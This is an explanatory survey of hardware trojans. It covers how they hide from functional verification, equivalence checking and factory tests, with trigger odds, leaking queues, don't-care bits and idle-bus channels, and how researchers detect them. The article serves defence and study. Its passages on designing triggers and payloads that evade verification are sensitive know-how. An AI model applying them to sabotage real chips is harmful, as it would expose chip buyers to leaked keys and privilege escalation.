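# Hardware trojans that pass verification and testing

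## What is a hardware trojan, and what do a chip's checks establish?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden and malicious change to a chip's design or to its silicon. The altered chip still does its ordinary job, so its buyer notices nothing. It also performs an extra action, called the payload, such as leaking an encryption key, giving an ordinary user administrator privileges, or shutting the chip down when an attacker chooses. Most trojans also have a trigger, which waits for a condition before the payload acts. The condition could be a particular input value, a counter reaching some number, or a reading from a temperature sensor. Other trojans have no trigger and run from the moment the chip is powered on. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, also counts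 the malicious removal or bypassing of existing circuitry as a trojan.

The worry about hardware trojans grew as many chip companies stopped making the chips they designed. The price of an advanced factory was climbing towards three billion dollars, so they sent their designs to foundries, factories that make chips for many customers. Most advanced foundries were outside the United States. A Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that "Trojan horses" could turn up in chips bound for military systems. The Pentagon bought only 1–2% of the world's chips, so it had little power to change where the industry built them. "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", the task force wrote, and it held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to recover its design)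 would reliably reveal an alteration.

That strong conclusion rested on little evidence. The task force cited a briefing by Randy Goodall of the industry consortium SEMATECH, and the slide it reprinted lists expert judgements but no measurements. Researchers have since taken many measurements. *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (2025), published through Sandia National Laboratories, cites 201 works even though it covers only techniques for use before manufacture.

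### Trojans, bugs and debugging features

A hardware trojan differs from a bug in that it is intentional. Sisejkovic and colleagues include intent in their definition, and treat a change made without it as equivalent to a random fault. Inspecting a chip under a microscope can reveal extra gates, but can't establish whether someone added them by mistake or as sabotage, because the gates could be identical in both cases.

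A test suite's good record of catching bugs is weak evidence that it will catch trojans. A bug sits wherever somebody made a mistake, and sooner or later a customer's software triggers it. An attacker chooses a trojan's location and trigger condition with the tests in mind.

Documented debugging features can be hard to tell apart from trojans because they can give the same powers. To make a chip testable, designers commonly add a scan chain, which links the chip's internal memory elements in one long line so that test equipment can load values into them and read values out. Access usually runs through a standard port called JTAG. Anyone who can use that port on a finished product may be able to read secrets out of it, so manufacturers often encrypt or destroy the interface after testing, as Sisejkovic and colleagues note. A scan chain is not a trojan, since the chip's owner knows about it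 and wanted it. A debugging function that a manufacturer left switched on and kept out of the manual is hidden but may not be malicious, though the buyer is equally exposed either way.

### From specification to packaged chip

A chip takes several forms on its way to a customer, and different people hold it in each one.

A chip starts as a specification, the statement of what it must do. This can be a prose document, a set of formal statements or a high-level software model. Fern's doctoral dissertation, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (2016), identifies the threat at this stage as pressure to adopt a weak algorithm or a vulnerable architecture. Engineers can test the high-level model, but every later check uses the specification as its standard, so a chip that faithfully implements a sabotaged specification passes them all. Most research on trojans assumes that the specification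 has not been sabotaged.

Designers then write the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), a kind of source code that describes how values move between the chip's registers from one clock tick to the next. A modern design can contain several hundred RTL modules, some of them bought from outside suppliers. A dishonest employee, a supplier, or someone who has tampered with the design software could add a trojan at this stage. The next check is functional verification, in which engineers simulate the RTL on many inputs and compare the results with a reference model. They also write assertions, statements that must always hold, such as "the bus never grants two requests at once", and watch for violations during simulation or try to prove that none can occur. Functional verification covers only the inputs engineers simulated and the properties they thought to write down.

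Next, synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. Whoever controls the software or edits its output could insert a trojan. The check at this stage is much stronger. Equivalence checking proves that the netlist gives the same outputs as the RTL for every possible input, and Fern describes the commercial tools for it as mature. But the RTL serves as the golden reference, the version that everyone assumes to be clean. If the RTL already contains a trojan, equivalence checking proves only that the netlist faithfully reproduces it.

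Placement and routing software then turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of the chip, built mostly from ready-made gates and memory elements called standard cells. Many companies hire an outside design house for this, and some hand over the RTL as well. Engineers check the layout's timing and confirm that its shapes obey the factory's rules. They also run a layout-versus-schematic comparison, in which software extracts the transistors and wires from the layout and compares them with the netlist. An extra gate in the layout would show up as a mismatch, provided that honest people run the comparison on the file that goes to the factory.

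The foundry receives that file and returns chips. Its staff could edit the layout or change the silicon's doping, the chemical treatment that makes a transistor conduct as it should. But they work under constraints. *A2*, by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, assumes an attacker at the foundry who cannot enlarge the chip or move existing parts, but who can use the empty space that layouts normally contain. Each check up to this point compared one file with another. The customer now has a physical chip and usually checks it with post-fabrication testing, which applies electrical inputs and compares the outputs with what the design should give.

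Packaging and distribution come last. An assembly firm could add a component inside the package, and a distributor could replace good chips with ones that contain a trojan. Manufacturers test the chips again after packaging, mostly with the same sort of electrical patterns.

Which of these positions should worry a chip's owner most? Sisejkovic and colleagues score them with two formulas:

E = κ / τ and I = τ · δ

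E is the effort of inserting a trojan tailored to the design, and I is the trojan's potential impact. The variable κ represents how much reverse engineering the attacker must do to understand the target, from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one, and δ is 1 without direct access to the design and 2 with it.

| Who inserts the trojan, and where | Effort E | Impact I |
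|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, in a block the design's owner buys | 1 | 1 |
| Owner's own employee, in the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| External design house, in the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry, in the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry, in the doping of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly firm, in the package | 2 | 2 |
| Distributor, by swapping devices | 2.5 | 2 |

An external design house with access to the RTL ranks worst on both measures. The ranking is plausible, but the numbers are rough. "Impact" leaves out what the payload does, and neither formula accounts for the checks a trojan must still pass. A trojan inserted in the RTL has to get through functional verification, while one inserted at the foundry only has to pass the tests on finished chips. The scores are also based on a single attacker, though Sisejkovic and colleagues think a targeted attack may be more likely to come from several parties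 working together.

### How the wrong gate passes a factory test

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects, such as a wire broken by a speck of dust or two wires wrongly joined by one. Nobody can try every input on a chip with billions of transistors, so test engineers work from a fault model, a simplified list of what can go wrong. The classic one is the stuck-at model, in which a single wire is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Software lists both faults for every wire in the intended netlist. For each fault, it searches for an input pattern that makes the faulty circuit give a different output from the good one. The factory applies the resulting patterns to every chip.

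An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. It has three wires, two inputs and an output, so the list contains six faults. Three patterns detect all six. Now suppose somebody has replaced the gate with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 whenever its two inputs are equal.

| Inputs | AND gives | XNOR gives | Stuck-at faults that the pattern exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | either input stuck at 0; output stuck at 0 |
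| 01 | 0 | 0 | first input stuck at 1; output stuck at 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | second input stuck at 1; output stuck at 1 |
| 00 | 0 | **1** | output stuck at 1, which 01 and 10 already expose |

The fourth pattern, 00, detects no additional faults, so an efficient test omits it, but it is the only input at which the two gates differ. The test therefore reaches 100% coverage of its fault list and still passes a gate that computes the wrong function.

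The share of input patterns left untested grows quickly with the number of inputs. An AND gate with n inputs needs n + 1 patterns: one with every input at 1, and one for each input with that input alone at 0. With eight inputs, that makes 9 of 256 possible patterns and leaves 247 untried. On a real chip, the patterns meant for neighbouring gates will often happen to put 00 on a two-input AND gate, so a crude swap would probably fail somewhere. Even so, full coverage of stuck-at faults does not mean the circuit computes the right function.

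Tests are even less likely to catch an added gate, because the software builds its list of faults from the intended netlist, which doesn't include that gate. No test pattern therefore targets it. A pattern could still expose the gate by chance if it met the trigger's condition and the payload's effect reached an output that the tester reads, but the attacker will have chosen a condition that makes this very unlikely.

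A chip's checks often miss even accidental errors, and they appear to be doing worse than before. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version back from the factory was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. Logic errors are a leading reason for making another version, but firmware, power and timing problems contribute too, so the other 95% did not necessarily have functional bugs that got past verification. Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) measures escaped bugs more directly for FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer loads after manufacture. It found that 87% of projects reported non-trivial bugs escaping into production. The 2026 study, with 604 participants across both kinds of chip, found that such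 escapes had increased. These are survey answers, and Siemens EDA sells verification tools, but even if the figures are considerably inflated, bugs regularly survive verification, which takes up about half of project time. Engineers learn about these bugs because something visibly misbehaves, and a trojan that hasn't been triggered gives them no such sign.

### Untested, unspecified and unmodelled behaviour

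A chip can pass every check and still contain behaviour that its buyer would object to. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

Untested behaviour is behaviour that the specification forbids but that no applied test reveals. In the XNOR example, the specification requires 0 at input 00, but the gate gives 1. Applying 00 would have exposed the error, but no test did so. Larger circuits also have input patterns that would expose such errors, but they are harder to find. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Tests can therefore easily miss a trojan that corrupts the sum for only one pair.

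Unspecified behaviour is behaviour that the specification neither requires nor forbids. Fern gives the example of a simple queue, a circuit that stores data until another part of the chip reads it. The specification usually doesn't define what the queue's output should be when nothing is reading it, because a correct design ignores the output at those times. Engineers call this a "don't care", meaning that the signal may take any value, including that of a secret key. More testing does not help. Even if a test ran every possible input and the key appeared on the output, the test would still pass, because no value counts as wrong at that moment. The remedy is to find where the specification leaves behaviour undefined and tighten it there.

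Unmodelled behaviour is behaviour of the physical chip that the verified model cannot express. RTL describes ones and zeros at clock ticks, so it leaves out wear and electric charge. The Defense Science Board warned in 2005 that slight shifts in a factory's process, or in the spacing of lines on the chip, could drastically shorten a component's life. A chip altered in this way matches its RTL exactly on the day of the test and fails years early. A2, the analog trojan that Yang and colleagues built, has a trigger that works by collecting charge on a capacitor. A single trojan can also combine different kinds of behaviour. A2's payload changes a processor's privilege setting, which the specification forbids, so only its trigger is unmodelled. Checking for unmodelled behaviour requires simulating the circuit's voltages and currents or measuring the chip itself, because further RTL simulation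 and assertions cannot cover quantities that the RTL leaves out.

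## How does a digital trojan stay inactive through every test?

A digital trojan's trigger is an ordinary circuit of gates and memory elements, so some series of inputs will set it off. The attacker needs a condition that tests will almost certainly miss, but that the attacker can produce on demand or that occurs on its own long after the chip ships.

### What a trigger waits for

The simplest trigger is a few gates that take k wires as input and output 1 when those wires carry a chosen k-bit pattern.

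A trigger with some memory can require a sequence of values. If the values must arrive consecutively, a random test is as unlikely to match four 16-bit values as a single 64-bit value. If other values may come in between, random tests are far more likely to activate the trigger. They produce any given 16-bit value about once every 65,536 inputs, so they complete a sequence of four after roughly 262,000.

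A third kind of trigger counts either clock ticks, which makes it a time bomb, or how often some event has happened. At a billion ticks a second, a 55-bit counter takes more than a year to run out, and no factory test lasts that long. Fern discusses defending against time bombs by cutting the chip's power at regular intervals, which restarts the counter. Engineers can then test the chip for longer than one interval, and any time bomb that could go off in use will go off during the test. If the trigger counts events, power cuts only limit how high the count can go, and testers still have to produce the event that many times.

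Jain, Zhou and Guin explain in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that testers can't use the scan chain to set a trojan's memory elements, because the attacker leaves them off the chain. They add that foundries often run the production tests themselves. An attacker there can look up the test patterns and pick a trigger condition that none of them meets.

Two recent papers describe variations that still depend on conditions tests rarely produce. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) includes triggers that fire when an expected event has not happened for a long time, or when an input comes very close to a secret value. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a sequence detector inside a standard cell, so that the netlist still lists the original cell.

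### The odds for random tests

Suppose a trigger waits for one k-bit value and testers apply random inputs. Each test matches all k bits with probability 2^−k and misses with probability 1 − 2^−k. All N tests miss with probability (1 − 2^−k)^N, so the chance that at least one of them activates the trojan is

P = 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^N

When N is much smaller than 2^k, this is very close to N / 2^k. A 32-bit trigger has about 4.3 billion values, and a billion random tests have a 21% chance of hitting the right one. For a 64-bit trigger, the chance with a billion tests is about 5 in 100 billion.

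Fern added trojans with triggers of several lengths to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, and counted the gates each trojan needed. The table lists those counts alongside the odds.

| Trigger length | Chance that a billion random tests activate it | Time to try every value at a billion a second | Gates in Fern's trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | practically certain | under a millionth of a second | 32 |
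| 32 bits | 21% | 4.3 seconds | 72 |
| 64 bits | 5 in 100 billion | 585 years | 125 |
| 128 bits | 3 in 10³⁰ | about 10²² years | 232 |

Going from 32 to 64 bits added 53 gates, so each extra bit takes fewer than two gates on average and doubles the number of values that testers have to try. A billion tests a second is also optimistic, since simulating a large design is far slower than running the finished chip.

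The formula assumes that every watched wire is equally likely to carry 0 or 1. Wires inside a circuit often carry one value more than the other, and an attacker can exploit that. If four internal signals each take their rarer value 1% of the time, independently of one another, all four take it at once in one of every 100 million tests on average. A trigger that watches these four wires is therefore about as unlikely to fire during testing as one that waits for a specific value on 27 wires that are equally likely to carry 0 or 1.

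### The malicious processor of 2008

Early hardware trojans each carried out one fixed attack. IBM researchers, for example, had simulated a 406-gate circuit that could only make an encryption chip leak its key. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues instead modified Leon3, an open-source general-purpose processor design of about 1.79 million gates, so that an attacker could later run almost any attack on it in software. They ran the altered versions on an FPGA with Linux.

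One version of the trojan added 959 gates to the processor, an increase of 0.05%. It monitors the data moving through the processor for a secret sequence of bytes, then disables the protection that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. A program with no special rights used this to gain administrator access. The attacker must first get that program onto the machine.

The other version added 1,341 gates, or 0.08%, and gave the processor a hidden mode in which it runs code invisible to the operating system. King and colleagues used it for two attacks. In one, the attacker sends a network packet that the operating system discards as junk. The packet carries a small hidden program that then lets the attacker log in to any account with a preset password. In the other, which they ran only in a simulator, hidden code collects users' passwords and sends them over the network.

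The login attack slowed a set of standard programs by 1.34% on average, barely more than the 1.32% slowdown when the intruder logged in with the real password and stole the same file. Leaving the hidden mode on all the time caused a 13% slowdown.

King and colleagues thought testing would not have caught the trojan. They calculated that a processor with modest caches has at least 2^655,872 internal states, and concluded that tests could well miss a trojan even if its designer took no precautions. They measured gates and speed, but did not test this conclusion on a verification team. The number of states alone doesn't establish it, because processors without trojans have just as many and engineers still test them usefully. Most states differ only in the data they hold, and a circuit that handles a few thousand data values correctly will normally handle the rest, but that assumption fails when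 a trojan reacts to one secret value.

### Aiming tests at rare conditions

Random tests mostly exercise conditions that also occur in ordinary use. Several groups have instead tried to target the conditions an attacker would choose.

An influential early method is MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", from 2009. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, begin with a clean netlist and simulate it to find signals that seldom take one of their two values. Their software then takes random test patterns and flips one bit at a time, keeping each flip that brings more of the rare values about. It carries on until every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times, typically 1,000. The hope is that the signals in the attacker's trigger will coincide at least once along the way. For a trigger made of q independent signals, the expected number of coincidences is

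S = c · N · p₂ · p₃ · … · p_q

where each p is the probability that a signal takes its rare value, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the tests. Take c = 1, N = 1,000 and signals that are each rare one time in ten. A two-signal trigger then fires about 100 times during the tests, and a four-signal trigger fires about once. With six signals the expected number is 0.01, so the tests will probably miss it.

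Ordinary factory test patterns also activate fewer triggers when the triggers depend on more signals. Across eight small benchmark circuits, they activated an average of 75% of sampled two-signal triggers but only 20% of four-signal ones. MERO matched or beat the coverage of random patterns with about 85% fewer tests. But many of the sampled trojans were poorly hidden, since a signal counted as rare if it took its rarer value up to 20% of the time. In one of the circuits, 100,000 random patterns activated 93% of the four-signal triggers. Activating a trojan wasn't always enough to detect it, and in that same circuit testers could see the payload's effect in only 30% of cases.

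MERO did far worse on a larger design, a MIPS processor, for which Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, cite a trigger coverage of 0.2%. A trigger built from four of 150 rare signals could be any of 20 million combinations. But one input can produce many rare values at once, and it then covers every trigger built only from those signals. Gohil and colleagues therefore looked for the largest sets of rare values that can occur together. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The program adds one signal at a time to a set, and its reward is the square of the set's size as long as some input could still produce all the rare values together. A solver then finds that input. They report 95.75% trigger coverage with 169 times fewer patterns than earlier techniques.

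A longer trigger also reduces the share of possible triggers that each test covers. A test that produces 50 of the 150 rare values covers 1.1% of all four-signal combinations but only 0.01% of eight-signal ones. However, coverage fell by no more than 2% when Gohil and colleagues increased the number of possible triggers at least 64-fold.

The list of rare signals is itself a bigger weakness, because a trigger doesn't need any rare signals. It can compare 64 ordinary data wires with a secret value, and each of those wires is 1 about half the time. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that conventional tests will catch triggers made of such common signals, but the formula for random tests shows that they will miss a long enough comparison.

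Fern ran into this problem with encryption circuits. AES begins by mixing the message with the key, and an attacker who doesn't know the key can't control any signal after that point. That leaves the message's 128 bits, none of them rarer than another. Fern's answer is to assume that the trigger uses at most k of the n available bits, and to choose tests in which every group of k bits takes every possible value. This needs far fewer tests than trying all n bits together. With four bits and k = 2, the five inputs 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 are enough, where a full test takes 16. In general the smallest set that Fern's method produces has

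C(n, ⌊k/2⌋) + C(n, k − ⌊k/2⌋ − 1)

tests, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For the 128 message bits that means about 2¹³ tests at k = 4, 2²³ at k = 8, 2⁴⁰ at k = 16 and 2⁶⁷ at k = 32. A trigger that must see its value m times multiplies the length of the test by m.

These tests are certain to activate any trigger of up to k bits, but at a billion tests a second, the set for k = 32 would take more than 3,000 years to run. A hundred seconds of random tests at the same speed would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a given 32-bit trigger. Random tests also do better if the trigger is longer than the tester assumed. Fern calculates that the set for k = 8 has a 5% chance of activating a 16-bit trigger, while the same number of random tests is almost certain to activate it.

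The useful part of Fern's argument is the claim that attackers don't have room for long triggers. This may be true at a foundry. Fern cites an experiment in which layout software couldn't fit even a trojan of 16 AND gates into a 99% full AES layout without rerouting the whole design. But an outside supplier who delivers a finished block faces practically no size limit, as Fern acknowledges, and a 64-bit trigger takes 125 gates.

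Testers who can read the RTL have a better option in concolic testing, a technique from software. It starts with a simulation on actual inputs and records every condition that decided which way the code branched. A solver then looks for inputs that would reverse one of those conditions, so that the next run takes the other branch. In 2018, Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues applied this technique to trojans in *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution*. They steer the search towards branches and assignments that ordinary simulation rarely reaches, because they assume a trigger must sit behind one of them. They report activating hard-to-reach trojans in large designs.

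A wider trigger does little to hide a trojan from this method. If the RTL compares a 64-bit input with a constant, the solver can take the constant straight from the code. Triggers that take many clock cycles to fire are harder to find, because the software has to follow the design through every cycle until the trigger fires. It can't find a trigger that waits for a counter to run for a year. The method also can't find a trojan added after the RTL stage, or one that has no trigger.

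Someone who buys a finished processor usually has neither its RTL nor its netlist. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to help such buyers in *COVERT* by using a similar processor whose design is public. They simulate the public design to find events that rarely happen inside it, such as a particular kind of memory error. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes programs meant to cause those events and revises them when they fail. The programs then run on the suspect processor.

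Hasan and colleagues tried this on two open-source processors, which they used as substitutes for commercial ones. They counted an event as rare if its signal took its less common value, or changed at all, in no more than 5% of clock cycles. The programs triggered 253 of 304 such events on one processor (83%) and 86 of 101 on the other (85%). For triggers that need several events, coverage ranged from about 60% to nearly 100% in different parts of the first processor.

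These are good results for a tester who doesn't have the design, but they measure whether the tests reached certain events, not whether they caught trojans. An attacker can easily create a condition much rarer than 5%, for instance by requiring a rare event and a secret 64-bit data value at the same time. Hasan and colleagues also excluded every signal that never changed while the public design ran its benchmark programs. An attacker might well start with those signals because they are the least active in the processor.

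### The trojans behind the success rates

A detection rate also depends on which trojans the researchers tried to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled triggers at random from the rare signals in their circuits and discarded those that no input could activate. Many other researchers use ready-made trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) describe a suite they developed because the field had no standard set for comparing methods. The suite gave researchers a common basis for comparison, but few of them seem to have checked it.

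In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examined 83 of the 106 designs in the TrustHUB collection and judged only three to be effective trojans. To count as effective, a design had to work as documented, do something malicious, stay hidden, and survive synthesis into gates.

One of the AES trojans has a trigger that is supposed to wait for four 128-bit values in order, which random testing would never produce. It does wait in simulation of the RTL, but after Krieg synthesised the design, the trigger switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset, without any of those values. The altered design also has an extra output port, which a customer would have to connect for the attack to work.

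Krieg used a solver to search for inputs that would activate the triggers in a number of the gate-level designs, and in almost all cases found none. By contrast, some triggers use a 4-bit counter, which can run out after 16 steps, so they may go off during routine verification.

These faults can raise or lower a detection rate. A trigger that is always on makes a test method look better than it is. If a trigger can never fire, a test method will seem to have missed a trojan, even though that trojan poses no danger. A tool that inspects the code without running it may get credit for spotting a circuit that synthesis would remove.

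The count of three out of 83 is strict, though, because failing any one of the four properties rules a design out. Krieg marks designs down for extra files and treats inconsistent indentation as a possible giveaway, but neither matters to someone testing a finished chip. Nine designs for a serial port fail only because the circuit around the trojan can't send data properly, while the trojan itself works and stays hidden. But at least 34 of the 83 fail because the malicious part doesn't survive synthesis. Results from those designs are weak evidence about trojans in real chips, and Krieg suggests that some researchers may need to repeat their experiments on corrected versions.

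## Can a trojan do harm without violating the specification?

A trojan whose payload violates the specification needs a rare trigger, because any test that activates it may fail. A payload that acts only where the specification sets no rule can run constantly, even during testing. Fern developed this idea at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with Kwang-Ting Cheng, who supervised the dissertation. Verification engineers usually ask whether a design does what its specification requires, and Fern also asks whether it does anything more.

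A chip has plenty of room for a payload that doesn't violate the specification, because only part of the chip does useful work in any clock cycle and the specification doesn't define what the rest should do. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) gives some examples: the signals in a floating-point unit while the processor carries out a branch instruction, the data lines of a bus between transfers, and the unused bits of a register.

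### A queue that leaks between reads

In 2019 Fern and Cheng, in *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, returned to Fern's example of a queue (or FIFO, for "first in, first out"), this time one that holds up to 16 bytes. Two signals control reading, called chip select and enable, and a byte should come out only when both are 1. The assertion that checks the output applies only then. Fern and Cheng added a shortcut that connects the queue's input straight to its output when chip select is 1 and enable is 0. For a queue that isn't empty or being reset, the four cases are:

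| Chip select | Enable | Does an assertion check the output? | Output of the clean queue | Output of the altered queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | next stored byte | next stored byte |
| 1 | 0 | **no** | keeps its last value | **whatever is arriving at the input** |
| 0 | 1 | no | keeps its last value | keeps its last value |
| 0 | 0 | no | keeps its last value | keeps its last value |

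The simulation did reach the second row, but no assertion failed because none applied there.

Whether this does any harm depends on who can see the output. If sensitive data passes through the queue, a part of the chip that can see only the output can read bytes before anyone has asked for them. Most buyers would say that this breaks an obvious rule, but nobody wrote that rule down. "Without violating the specification" refers to the specification as written, and specifications mostly describe what a chip should compute. They seldom cover who may learn what, which is the kind of rule that information-flow proofs start from.

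### Don't cares in the source code

The queue's designers never thought about the second row. Elsewhere, designers leave behaviour unspecified on purpose. They can assign the value X to a signal in the RTL, which lets the synthesis software pick 0 or 1, whichever saves gates. In simulation, X instead stands for a value the simulator can't determine. *X Propagation Woes* explains that RTL simulators often turn such an unknown into a definite value and so hide bugs. Krieg's *Toggle MUX* shows that an attacker can use this quirk to build a trojan's trigger.

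Fern exploits the synthesis meaning of X. One small example circuit has a 4-bit output and a control signal with four settings. Three settings each select an operation on the input data, and the fourth leaves all four output bits as X. Any of the 16 possible outputs is correct at that setting, including one that equals the secret key. Fern altered the circuit to output the key there. A commercial equivalence checker accepted both the altered RTL and an altered netlist when each was compared with the clean RTL.

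Even a perfect checker would have accepted these trojans, because the RTL allows the leaking circuit. RTL that contains don't cares describes a family of circuits, and the checker verifies only that the netlist belongs to that family.

Fern's larger example is a publicly available processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, with more than 300,000 gates. It takes a point P on a curve and a secret key k, and computes G = kP, which means adding P to itself k times. Someone who knows P and G can't feasibly work out k. Only the final coordinates matter, so verification engineers normally ignore the outputs during intermediate steps. At one of these steps, the designers had left some register controls as don't cares, which made the value on one output undefined. Fern's trojan puts the key on that output during that step, so anyone watching the outputs can read it, even though the processor still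 produces the right answer.

Most don't cares are useless to an attacker. A don't care is dangerous only if the chip can reach the situation where it occurs and its value travels to a point the attacker can observe. Fern tests each don't-care bit by making two copies of the circuit, one with the bit fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. An equivalence checker, which can't detect the trojan itself, then searches for an input that makes the copies differ. If such an input exists, a trojan could hide in that bit.

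The processor had 538 don't-care bits, and each took a few minutes to check:

- 231 were safe.
- 35 were definitely dangerous. Two of these were the ones Fern had already found by hand and used for the trojan. The other 33 were new.
- 272 were possibly dangerous, because the checker's example might depend on a state the processor never enters. A second tool showed that 39 of them were in code that can't run.

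### Messages on an idle bus

The parts of a chip exchange data over a shared set of wires called a bus. In AXI4, a widely used bus protocol from the chip designer Arm, a "valid" signal marks when the data lines carry meaningful data. While it is 0, the protocol allows any value on the lines. Fern used these idle cycles to carry hidden messages. So that the receiver can tell a message from leftover values, the sender also sets a control signal, which means nothing during an idle cycle, to a combination that ordinary traffic doesn't use.

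In one simulation, an altered bus let two peripherals exchange data, although neither should have seen the other's. More than 50 protocol assertions supplied by Arm checked the signals, and none failed. The extra circuitry took up no more than 3% of the bus's logic and did not slow the bus down.

Fern then built a complete Linux system on an FPGA, with an administrator and an ordinary user. When the administrator's program moved data within memory, the altered bus also copied the data to a second memory. The ordinary user was allowed to read this second memory but not the original locations. The trojan added about 1% to the programmable part of the chip.

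The attack requires changes in more than one place, because a hidden channel needs both a sender and a receiver. In the Linux system, Fern altered the bus and the controller of the second memory. A supplier of one small block couldn't do all of this alone, though a dishonest engineer with access to the whole RTL could.

Fern came across this type of trojan by studying the errors that a test suite missed. In mutation testing, engineers put deliberate errors into a design and see which ones the tests miss. Fern put 1,183 errors, one at a time, into the controller for a serial port (a UART), and a commercial suite of 80 tests missed 110 of them. Fern picked out the 32 that changed something an attacker could see or changed which functions the tests appeared to cover, although an engineer would normally dismiss many of the 110 as harmless.

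The three errors ranked most dangerous all made the controller's data lines change when nobody was reading from it. There was no reason to check the lines then, so the tests didn't. Fern turned this into a trojan that put a 32-bit value of the attacker's choice on the bus during every write. Tools that search for rarely used circuitry would probably miss it, because writes are frequent. One extra rule in the bus checker, that the data lines may change only during a reset or in response to a read, caught all three errors and the trojan.

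### The price of specifying everything

One extra rule can expose a trojan, but writing rules for everything can make a chip larger. Fern measured this effect on the elliptic-curve processor. Replacing all 305 don't-care bits in the main module with zeros made it 8% larger, while replacing only the 35 that were definitely dangerous added 0.04%. Once those bits have fixed values, an equivalence checker will catch a trojan that uses them, as long as the RTL was free of trojans when the engineers set the values.

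A bus is harder to fix because its data and address lines are typically 32 or 64 bits wide, and forcing them all to zero during idle cycles means adding switching logic to hundreds of wires. Fern suggests forcing only the few control signals that could mark a hidden message. The data lines could still carry one, but the receiver would have trouble detecting when it was being sent. Another option is to add checks to the simulation instead of logic to the chip, for instance a check that a control signal keeps its last valid value until the next transfer. Engineers have to write each check by hand, and each check suits only designs that behave that way.

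### Asking a solver whether a signal matters

Fern and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this expense. If a signal has no meaning under some condition, then nothing important should depend on it under that condition. Engineers can check this without deciding what the signal's value ought to be. Call the signal x, the condition C and one of the design's outputs o. They give a solver the formula

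C ∧ (o[x=x₀] ⊕ o[x=x₁])

The expression o[x=x₀] is the output when x has the value x₀, and o[x=x₁] is the output when x has some other value x₁ and everything else stays the same. The symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when the two outputs differ, and ∧ means "and". The formula is therefore true when C holds and changing x alone changes the output. If the solver proves that this can't happen, x is harmless to that output under C. If it can happen, the solver returns an example, and an engineer has to find out why a supposedly meaningless signal affects the output.

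For example, a device might store one bit, x, from a bus when "valid" is 1 and keep its old bit when "valid" is 0. Here C is "valid is 0". In a clean device, the outputs for x = 0 and x = 1 then both equal the old bit, so the formula can't be satisfied. Now suppose a trojan also stores x whenever a secret marker is 1. With "valid" at 0 and the marker at 1, the solver finds that x = 0 and x = 1 give different outputs. Its example shows both the leak and the marker that triggers it.

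Fern and colleagues tried the method on two designs, each with and without a trojan that receives hidden messages from a bus.

| Design | Gates in clean version | Bus signals checked | Flagged in clean version | Flagged with trojan | Time per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder with a bus connection | 839 | 4 | 0 | 2 | under 1 second |
| Serial-port controller | 5,829 | 3 | 0 | 3 | under 9 seconds |

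The method made no errors here, but both designs are tiny and the same researchers made the trojans and the detector. The software that translated the RTL into formulas could also handle only some designs. Fern and colleagues also tried a commercial equivalence checker as the solver, since such tools can handle industrial designs. It found the trojan in the adder but could not analyse the serial-port controller, which stores bus signals before using them. The checker analysed each clock cycle separately and could not track the stored signals from one cycle to the next.

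Comparing two copies of a design also helps detect other kinds of trojans. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) uses it as part of a formal proof to detect trojans with long triggers.

### Finding the gaps

The solver can only check the pairs of signal and condition it is given. For a standard bus, an engineer can get many of these pairs from the protocol. For an arbitrary design there is no ready list, and in 2017 Fern and colleagues described the work of identifying the pairs as "still far from complete". Mutation testing can suggest some, but it requires rerunning the test suite for each deliberately introduced error.

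The 2019 method gets the pairs from a verification team's existing assertions. Fern and Cheng simulate the design and record, for each signal and clock tick, whether any assertion was checking that signal. Software condenses the unchecked moments into a short list of conditions, and a solver examines each one. If the unchecked signal is itself an output, any change in it affects an output by definition, so the solver instead checks whether the signal stays at 0, stays at 1 or keeps its previous value. If any of these holds, the signal can't be carrying new information.

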